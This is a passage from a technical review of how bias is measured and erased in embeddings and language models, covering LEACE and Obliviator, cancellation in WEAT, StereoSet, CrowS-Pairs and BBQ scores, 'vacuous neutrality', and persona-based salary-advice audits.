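In the small example, the average of "engineer" and "pilot" is (0, 3.5, 3.5), and the average of "secretary" and "nurse" is (0, 3.5, −3.5). The jobs are equidistant, but a linear classifier can tell the groups apart. The LEACE method makes the averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible:

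1. Subtract the overall average and whiten the vectors.
2. Remove the directions that correlate with the group labels.
3. Undo the whitening and add the average back.

For the four jobs, this sets the third number to 0. "Engineer" and "nurse" both become (0, 3, 0), and "pilot" and "secretary" both become (0, 4, 0). This removes the stereotype, but also anything else the third number represented, such as the difference between technical and caring work.

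Erasure doesn't guarantee equidistance either. If all four jobs then had 1 as their first number, the averages would still be equal, so no linear predictor could recover the stereotype. But "nurse", at (1, 3, 0), would have a cosine of 0.95 with "he" and 0.57 with "she".

Classifiers can also sometimes distinguish groups whose average scores are equal. Suppose half the women in a data set have a score of 1 and half have −1, while all the men have 0. Both averages are 0, but squaring the scores reveals every person's gender. Equal averages don't guarantee equal selection rates either, since a cutoff at 0.5 would select half the women and none of the men.

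Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, tested how much information earlier methods leave for nonlinear classifiers, using biographies labeled by gender and two sets of social media posts labeled by race. In their two main comparisons, the best earlier method still let a classifier guess the group 8 to 14 percentage points more accurately than always choosing the larger group. Their method, Obliviator, repeatedly adjusts the vectors to reduce a measure of statistical dependence that is zero only when the vectors and the group are independent. It brought their strongest classifiers to about the level of guessing.

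This is good evidence of erasure, though one failed attack doesn't prove that all others would fail. Belrose and colleagues conjectured that protecting against every nonlinear classifier without damaging the vectors is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, the vectors could contain the information in encrypted form.

### Why useful vectors keep revealing gender

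*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) describes when erasure would be complete. One network is trained to produce an erased vector, and another to rebuild the original from the erased vector plus the gender label. If the rebuilding is perfect and the erased vector is independent of gender, the method has removed gender and kept everything else.

The proof assumes that everything else in the original vector is independent of gender. Simai and colleagues call this assumption idealized and point out that, without it, removing gender completely means losing some of the other information. In their simulation, small departures from independence did only a little damage. But occupation can depend strongly on gender. If most nurses in the data are women, a vector that reveals someone is a nurse also reveals that the person is probably a woman.

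The same problem can make a successful erasure unfair in a different way. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's vectors for short biographies, then tested how well a classifier identified each person's profession. For each profession, they measured the gap between the shares of women and men whom the classifier identified correctly, then combined the gaps across professions.

| Vectors and classifier | Accuracy | Gap between women and men |
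|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| Erased vectors | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| Erased vectors, classifier refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 |

Erasure more than halved the gap, with little loss of accuracy. But when the researchers refitted the profession classifier to the erased vectors, about two-thirds of the improvement disappeared. This second result applies to any developer who trains a new classifier on erased vectors. Although logistic regression, the linear method they used to test the erasure, could no longer recover gender, the classifier still treated men and women in the same profession quite differently.

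He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, offer a likely explanation. They studied images, but their proof applies to any vectors. Suppose 80% of the men in a data set are surgeons and 20% are nurses, and the reverse is true of the women. If men and women in the same job have the same average score on some linear measure, the difference between the overall averages is:

average for men − average for women = (0.8 − 0.2) × (average for surgeons − average for nurses)

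If a larger share of men than women are surgeons and the rest are nurses, a measure that depends only on job and distinguishes the two will have different averages for men and women. Making the averages equal requires scoring men and women differently within at least one job. For example, if 80% of men and 20% of women are surgeons, and surgeons score 1 and nurses 0, men average 0.8 and women 0.2. Lowering every man's score by 0.3 and raising every woman's by 0.3 makes both averages 0.5, but female surgeons now score 1.3 and male surgeons 0.7. Anyone who knows a person's job can then tell their gender from the score.

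He and colleagues found this pattern in practice. They applied LEACE to vectors of celebrity photographs from four vision models, and in all four, the vectors still held information about the erased attribute among pictures with the same task label. They also erased whether the patient had a chest tube from vectors of chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung. An attacker with only the erased vectors did worse at inferring who had a tube than one who knew only the diagnosis, which could have looked like successful erasure. But among patients with the same diagnosis, the vectors still revealed who had a tube.

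A proposed version of LEACE equalizes the group averages within each task label instead. It recovered most of the task performance that ordinary LEACE had lost on the X-rays. It doesn't hide what the label itself reveals, so in the invented data set someone could still guess that a surgeon is probably a man. A developer has to decide which of these two kinds of information to remove.

### Do embedding scores predict bias in applications?

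Embeddings affect people through the applications that use them. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested whether changes in WEAT scores correlate with changes in application bias. They trained word2vec and fastText embeddings, made them more or less biased, and built a system on each version. Across hundreds of trained models, they found no correlation that held in every setting.

They changed the bias either by removing stereotypical or counter-stereotypical sentences from the training text or by moving words closer together or further apart after training. They chose these methods partly because both can break up clusters of the kind that Gonen and Goldberg found, while removing a gender direction cannot. The lack of correlation is therefore not just a result of superficial debiasing.

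For each system, they compared groups on precision (the share of the system's positive answers that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases it finds).

| Task | Relation between WEAT and application bias |
|---|---|
| Working out which person an English pronoun refers to | Moderate positive correlation with word2vec, none with fastText |
| Detecting English hate speech against women and men | None overall; for recall, positive when they moved the words and negative when they changed the text |
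| Detecting Spanish hate speech against women | No positive correlation; moderately negative for precision with fastText |
| Detecting Spanish hate speech against migrants | No overall trend; positive for recall only with fastText and changed text |

WEAT did best on the pronoun task, which uses much the same career words as the WEAT tests. The hate speech results show that other factors can also matter a lot. Before any change to the embeddings' bias, the fastText system's precision was 10 points higher for hate speech against men than against women, while the word2vec system's was 4 points lower for hate speech against men, even though both embeddings were trained on the same kind of tweets.

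Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues reasonably advise developers to test applications directly, but their study covers only classification tasks and older embeddings with one vector per word. The Spanish results rest on fewer data points and new word lists. Most importantly for the equidistance condition, WEAT can be zero even when every word is biased, so the lack of correlation they found may be partly due to the metric.

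An application's bias can also come from outside the embedding. Schröder and colleagues warn in their draft that a test of a finished system can mix the embedding's bias with bias that the task introduces, so they still see a need for metrics that examine the embedding directly.

Replacing WEAT with a metric that meets the equidistance condition would remove WEAT's false zeros but not necessarily the mismatch. Even SAME captured only part of the gender bias in the BERT models that Schröder and colleagues trained on text with known biases.

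A metric can also rank occupations correctly within each model and still rank the models wrongly, because classifiers can differ in how strongly they respond to the same embedding bias. Suppose model A has an average embedding bias of 0.1 and its classifier doubles the bias of every occupation, while model B has an average of 0.2 and its classifier halves it. Within each model, the occupations with the largest embedding biases also have the largest application biases. But model A, which has the lower embedding bias, has an average application bias of 0.2, while model B has 0.1.

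An embedding score may therefore be more useful for finding which occupations need attention than for choosing between models. This also makes the case against embedding metrics narrower than the title of Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues' paper suggests, because they correlated one WEAT score per embedding with one measure of application bias.

Changing an embedding can affect an application more reliably if the change removes enough information. Akbari and colleagues measured how often a classifier assigned each sentiment to social media posts in African American English and in standard American English. As Obliviator removed information about race, the difference between the two groups shrank for vectors from both BERT and a much larger DeepSeek model. The experiment covered only one task, with labels for the protected group, but it shows that embeddings do affect applications.

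### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who call an embedding unbiased may mean that neutral words have no measured association with a group, that nobody can recover group information from the vectors, or that a system using the vectors treats groups equally. The table shows what each claim implies.

| If this is true | Are neutral words equidistant? | Is group information unrecoverable? | Is treatment equal? |
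|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral words are equidistant | Yes | No, they can still cluster by stereotype | Only in narrow cases |
| Group information is unrecoverable | No, all jobs can lean male equally | Yes | Selection rates are equal if the system uses nothing else; error rates may differ |
| Treatment is equal | No | No | Yes |

Equidistance guarantees equal treatment when an application compares the same vectors the tester used. If "nurse" is equally similar to "he" and "she", a search for "nurse" will not rank a document with the vector for "he" above one with the vector for "she". The guarantee doesn't cover documents that contain other words, or a classifier trained on the vectors.

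Full independence is a stronger property. If the vectors are statistically independent of gender, so is any decision based on them alone, and men and women have the same chance of selection. This result holds only if the system receives no gender clues from elsewhere, such as a separate field for first names. The independence must also hold for the people the system will assess, since an eraser fitted to one data set may work less well on another.

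Conversely, we can infer little about an embedding from a system's fair treatment of people. A company that chose applicants by lottery would give men and women equal chances no matter how biased its embedding was. A developer can also correct for biased scores, for example by setting different cutoffs for different groups where the law allows it.

Equal selection rates are also only one meaning of equal treatment. Suppose 80 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women are surgeons. A program whose decisions are independent of gender might label 50 people in each group as surgeons. Even if it made as few mistakes as possible, it would recognize all 20 female surgeons but miss 30 of the 80 male surgeons, and it would wrongly label 30 women as surgeons.

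## Do scores for current language models hide bias in the same way?

Most bias tests for language models no longer use cosines. They compare the probabilities that a model assigns to sentences, or examine its answers. This avoids problems such as unequal vector lengths, but many of the scores are still averages in which opposite biases cancel, as in the WEAT effect size.

### Why 50% counts as unbiased

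*StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020) contains 16,995 test items about 321 terms for social groups, such as professions and religions. Each item includes a stereotype, an "anti-stereotype" that contradicts it, and something unrelated. For "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", the options are "soft", "determined" and "fish". A term's stereotype score is the percentage of its items on which the model gives the stereotype a higher probability than the anti-stereotype. The overall score is the average over all terms.

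*CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020) scores a model by the percentage of its 1,508 sentence pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotypical sentence. When a pair contrasts "John" with "Shaniqua", the model could favor one sentence just because its name is more common, so the method scores only the words that the two sentences share. It hides one shared word at a time, records the log-probability that the model assigns to that word, and adds up the results.

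The ideal score on both benchmarks is 50%. On CrowS-Pairs, BERT scored 60.5% and its relative ALBERT 67.0%. But Nadeem and colleagues acknowledge that a model can score 50% either by preferring neither kind of statement or by preferring an equal number of each, as their hypothetical ideal model does.

Let p be the probability a model assigns to the stereotype when the only options are the stereotype and the anti-stereotype. The table shows four invented models, each tested on both halves of a list.

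| p on first half | p on second half | Average p | Items on which the stereotype wins | Average distance from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.4 |
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.01 |
| 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 100% | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 100% | 0.4 |

The first model strongly prefers the stereotype on half the items and its opposite on the rest, yet it gets the same perfect score as the second model, which is nearly neutral on every item. The third model is also nearly neutral but gets the worst possible score, because the percentage counts a tiny preference the same as a strong one.

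### Neutral on every item

The analogue of the equidistance condition is that a score b should equal its no-bias value b₀ exactly when the model is neutral on every item:

b = b₀ if and only if pᵢ = 0.5 for every item i

The average of p gives no false alarms, but it gives a false zero in the first row of the table. The percentage can give both. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation*, score StereoSet with a formula that counts only strict wins. A model with p exactly 0.5 on every item would therefore score 0%, which they interpret as a complete preference for anti-stereotypes. Exact ties are rare, but near-ties are a practical problem. BiasEdit, one of the debiasing methods they test, trains a model to give both continuations equal probability. If it left every p at 0.501, it would have almost completely succeeded, but the stereotype score would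 be 100%.

Nangia and colleagues came close to stating the item-level condition. They wrote that an unbiased model would score 50% and have confidence scores bunched tightly around zero. The benchmark's main score leaves out the second requirement.

Liu (2024), in *Robust Evaluation Measures for Evaluating Social Biases in Masked Language Models*, objects that counting wins discards most of the information in the scores. Liu instead fits one bell curve to the scores of the stereotypical sentences and another to those of the anti-stereotypical ones, then measures how much the curves differ. This too can give a false zero, because it ignores which sentences are paired. If the stereotypical sentences in two pairs score −10 and −20 and their partners score −20 and −10, the curves are identical even though the model strongly prefers one sentence in each pair.

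The average distance from 0.5 does meet the condition, as the average absolute bias does for cosines. But a preference on a single item can have a cause other than bias. A model might give "soft" a higher probability than "determined" in almost any sentence because "soft" is more common. Averaging preferences over many items removes such effects if they favor stereotypes and anti-stereotypes equally often. The strict condition suits CrowS-Pairs better than StereoSet because CrowS-Pairs compares the same words across two groups. For StereoSet, a tester could also run each item with the groups swapped and see whether the preference changes.

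Either way, the test items have to be sound. The online repository for *CrowS-Pairs* now carries a warning that the benchmark may not be a good indicator of bias, because later research found noise and unreliable data in it.

### Cancellation between categories

Word frequency is a less likely explanation when whole categories lean in opposite directions. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) measured how often reward models, which score answers during training to teach a language model which ones people prefer, scored StereoSet's anti-stereotype above the stereotype. For Skywork-8B, the reported log-odds convert to 49% overall, which looks neutral, but to 36% for gender, 42% for professions, 57% for race and 60% for religion. Chance is unlikely to explain the gender and race results, which are based on 242 and 976 pairs respectively.

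An overall score can fall on the opposite side of neutral from the score for one group. In *WinoQueer-NL*, the Dutch test of bias against LGBTQ+ people, XLM-RoBERTa scored 37.41% overall, below the neutral 50%, but 90.46% on items about transgender people.

Some scoring rules don't let opposite biases cancel. The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) includes questions about two people from different groups where the text doesn't reveal, for instance, which of them was irresponsible, so the only correct answer is "unknown". *ImplicitBBQ* (2026), a newer test with the same kind of scoring, reports accuracy on such questions, and a model can reach 100% only by answering "unknown" every time. The test also reports a signed bias score, in which opposite biases can cancel. A model that blamed the stereotyped person in 50 of 100 questions and the other person in the other 50 would have a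 bias score of 0 and an accuracy of 0%.

### Ten models in eight languages

In *Lost in Translation* (October 2026), Kumar asked whether a lower average score in another language means that a model is less biased in that language. Kumar audited ten open models with 7 to 11 billion parameters, using Google Translate to translate 362 English items, mostly from StereoSet and BBQ, into Spanish, French, Chinese, Arabic, Korean, Swahili and Hindi. Each item's score compares the average probability per token (a word or piece of a word) of the stereotyped continuation with that of its opposite, so 0.5 means no preference.

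Wording alone can change such scores. To measure this effect, Kumar also reworded the English items, mainly by translating them into German, Finnish or Japanese and back.

The average score was 0.536 in English, and every model scored lower in every other language (70 drops out of 70). The average drop ranged from 0.007 in Spanish to 0.030 in Hindi. In Hindi, Korean and Swahili, it was clearly larger than the change from rewording the English items. The share of items on which the stereotype scored higher fell from 63% in English to 51% in Swahili, so an auditor who looked only at that share would consider the models almost perfectly unbiased in Swahili.

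The individual items give a different picture. If translation merely weakened the models' stereotypes, items with high scores in English should still have had relatively high scores afterward. Kumar measured how well an item's score before a change predicted its score after it:

| Change | Correlation between item scores |
|---|---|
| English item reworded in English | 0.48 |
| English item translated | 0.23 |
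| English item translated, faithful translations only | 0.27 |
| Hindi translation reworded in Hindi | 0.84 |
| Spanish translation reworded in Spanish | 0.82 |

The last two figures show that the Hindi and Spanish scores are not just random noise. These figures make the scores look somewhat better than they are, because those rewordings stayed close to the original and kept the words that distinguish the two continuations.

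The models did not become indifferent either. The average distance from 0.5 was 0.12 in English and between 0.11 and 0.16 in six of the other languages. It was 0.08 in Hindi, and Kumar attributes this lower figure to longer sentences, which dilute the effect of a single word. Even in English, the average score was only 0.036 above neutral, less than a third of the average distance, which means many preferences were already canceling each other out before translation.

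One item describes an elderly woman who either needs constant help setting up a smartphone or manages by herself. In English, three models scored between 0.83 and 0.93, strongly favoring the stereotype. In Spanish, they scored 0.72, 0.51 and 0.32, which average 0.52 even though only one model is close to neutral.

Across all the models and languages, 32% of clear preferences for a stereotype in English became roughly neutral after translation, and 23% reversed. After rewording in English, the figures were 16% and 15%. The lower averages therefore come partly from weaker preferences and partly from opposite ones. Kumar concludes that a lower average does not show that a model is fairer, and the evidence supports this. The evidence also doesn't show that the models are equally biased in every language, since a translated item may no longer express a stereotype that people in that culture hold.

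On the ambiguous BBQ questions, the models rated "unknown" above both groups on 4% of items in English and 6% to 21% in other languages. This increase looks like an improvement, but the models might also favor "unknown" because they understand the other languages less well. Kumar's score doesn't measure it because the score compares only the two groups.

### Neutral because the model can't do the task

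Manduru and Domeniconi (2025), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, call it "vacuous neutrality" when a model gets a low bias score because it guesses, always picks the same option or indiscriminately declines to answer. They used BBQ to test nine small models with 0.5 to 5 billion parameters. Almost all the bias scores were within about 15 points of zero on a scale from −100% to 100%.

The models differed much more in competence. Phi-3.5-Mini had an F1 score above 90% on ambiguous questions. The Qwen models, whose bias scores were consistently near zero, had an F1 of only about 16%, roughly what a model would get by always choosing the same letter. If the correct answers are spread evenly over A, B and C, such a model has an F1 of 50% for the letter it chooses and 0% for the other two, which averages to 17%. Manduru and Domeniconi found that Qwen2.5-3B did rely heavily on a single option.

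In questions about disability, the same model named the group that the stereotype targets about 154 times as often as the other group. Even this imbalance may not show up in a bias score, because BBQ includes both negative questions, such as who was irresponsible, and non-negative ones. A model that always names the same group agrees with the stereotype on the negative questions and contradicts it on the non-negative ones, so its bias score is zero if there are equal numbers of each.

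The arithmetic in that case resembles cancellation, but the model isn't expressing opposite stereotypes, because its answer doesn't depend on the question. Random guessing resembles cancellation even less, because a model that guesses has p = 0.5 on every item and so meets the item-level condition perfectly. Reporting every item would expose a model with strong opposite preferences but not one that guesses. Detecting guessing requires questions with correct answers, which StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs don't have.

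StereoSet does include a partial safeguard. Its language modeling score, lms, is the percentage of comparisons in which a model prefers a meaningful continuation to an unrelated one. Nadeem and colleagues combine this with the stereotype score, ss:

icat = lms × min(ss, 100 − ss) / 50

A random guesser scores 50 on both lms and ss, which gives it a combined score of 50 out of 100. But a competent model gets the full 100 if its strong preferences in opposite directions cancel out.

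### Exam questions and salary advice

A score near zero can also be correct but irrelevant to how people use the model. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues, 2025) gave models personas, which are short descriptions of a person such as "female", "Hispanic" or "refugee", and compared the results on three tasks.

In the first, four models took on the personas and answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used knowledge test. Of 720 comparisons between personas, only 5 were statistically significant, and 2 remained so after correction for multiple testing. If each test had a 5% false-positive rate, chance would have produced about 36. The tests were therefore probably too conservative to detect small differences with only 100 questions per subject. They also compared only total scores, so if a model answered ten questions correctly only as a woman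 and ten others only as a man, the differences would cancel.

In the second task, the user had the persona and asked the model whether an answer was right. In every statistically significant case, it accepted women's answers more often than men's, even when the answers were wrong.

In the third task, a user with a given persona asked what salary to request for a job in Denver. The researchers collected 30 replies for each combination of persona, field and seniority. This time 111 of 400 comparisons were significant, compared with about 20 expected by chance. The models often advised women to ask for substantially less than men, and refugees mostly got lower figures than other migrants. The researchers then combined the personas with the highest averages into a "male Asian expatriate" and those with the lowest into a "female Hispanic refugee". The models advised the expatriate to ask for significantly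 more in 35 of 40 comparisons. Because this pair combines the extremes, that result is not typical of other pairs.

The model played the persona in the exam but advised the persona in the salary task, so the two tasks differ in more than subject. The models date from around 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. The study still shows that equal exam accuracy is poor evidence of equal advice.

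### What item-level scores add, and what they cost

Answers to individual questions can reveal that a bias score changed for a reason other than the model's preferences. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) examines the common practice of reporting what share of a model's answers are stereotyped, leaving out the questions it declines. Suppose a model answers ten questions, six of them with a stereotype. After safety training, it declines four, three of which it had answered without a stereotype. The share rises from 60% to 83%, although none of the remaining answers has changed. The researchers had claimed that safety training raised this share, but when they followed each question through training, the rise was no larger than they would expect from the change in which questions the model answered.

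The main cost is noise. Sun (2026), in *From Language to Country to Valence*, asked six models to choose between a stereotype and its opposite ten times for each of 12,000 items based on Reddit posts. If X of the k answers to an item are stereotyped, its score is:

B = 2|X − k/2| / k

This score is 0 for an even split and 1 if all the answers agree, so opposite preferences on different items can't cancel. But even a perfectly balanced model usually won't split ten answers exactly five to five. Sun calculates that it would score 0.246 on average if its answers were independent. This average shrinks only with the square root of the number of answers, to about 0.08 for 100 answers and 0.025 for 1,000.

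Most of the commercial models' averages were below 0.246, so their answers split more evenly than coin flips would. One possible reason is that the models tend to choose whichever option comes first. If each option comes first five times, always choosing the first produces a five-five split, which is another case of vacuous neutrality.

Squaring the imbalance instead of taking its absolute value makes the noise easier to remove. With m = 2X/k − 1, (k·m² − 1)/(k − 1) averages zero for a balanced model, for any number of independent answers. Its average is positive if the model has a real preference in either direction. Like B, it discards the direction, so a tester should report the signed average too.

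Sentence probabilities don't have this sampling noise. In Kumar's audit, scoring the same sentences twice gave identical results. But rewording an English item changed its score, and these changes had a standard deviation of 0.20, larger than the typical score's distance from neutral of 0.12. If the original and the rewording contribute equally to this variation, a tester would need about 50 wordings to estimate one item's score with a standard error of 0.02, or about 18,000 wordings for all 362 items. Detecting an average shift of 0.02 between two languages would take far fewer, about 850 items by Kumar's estimate.
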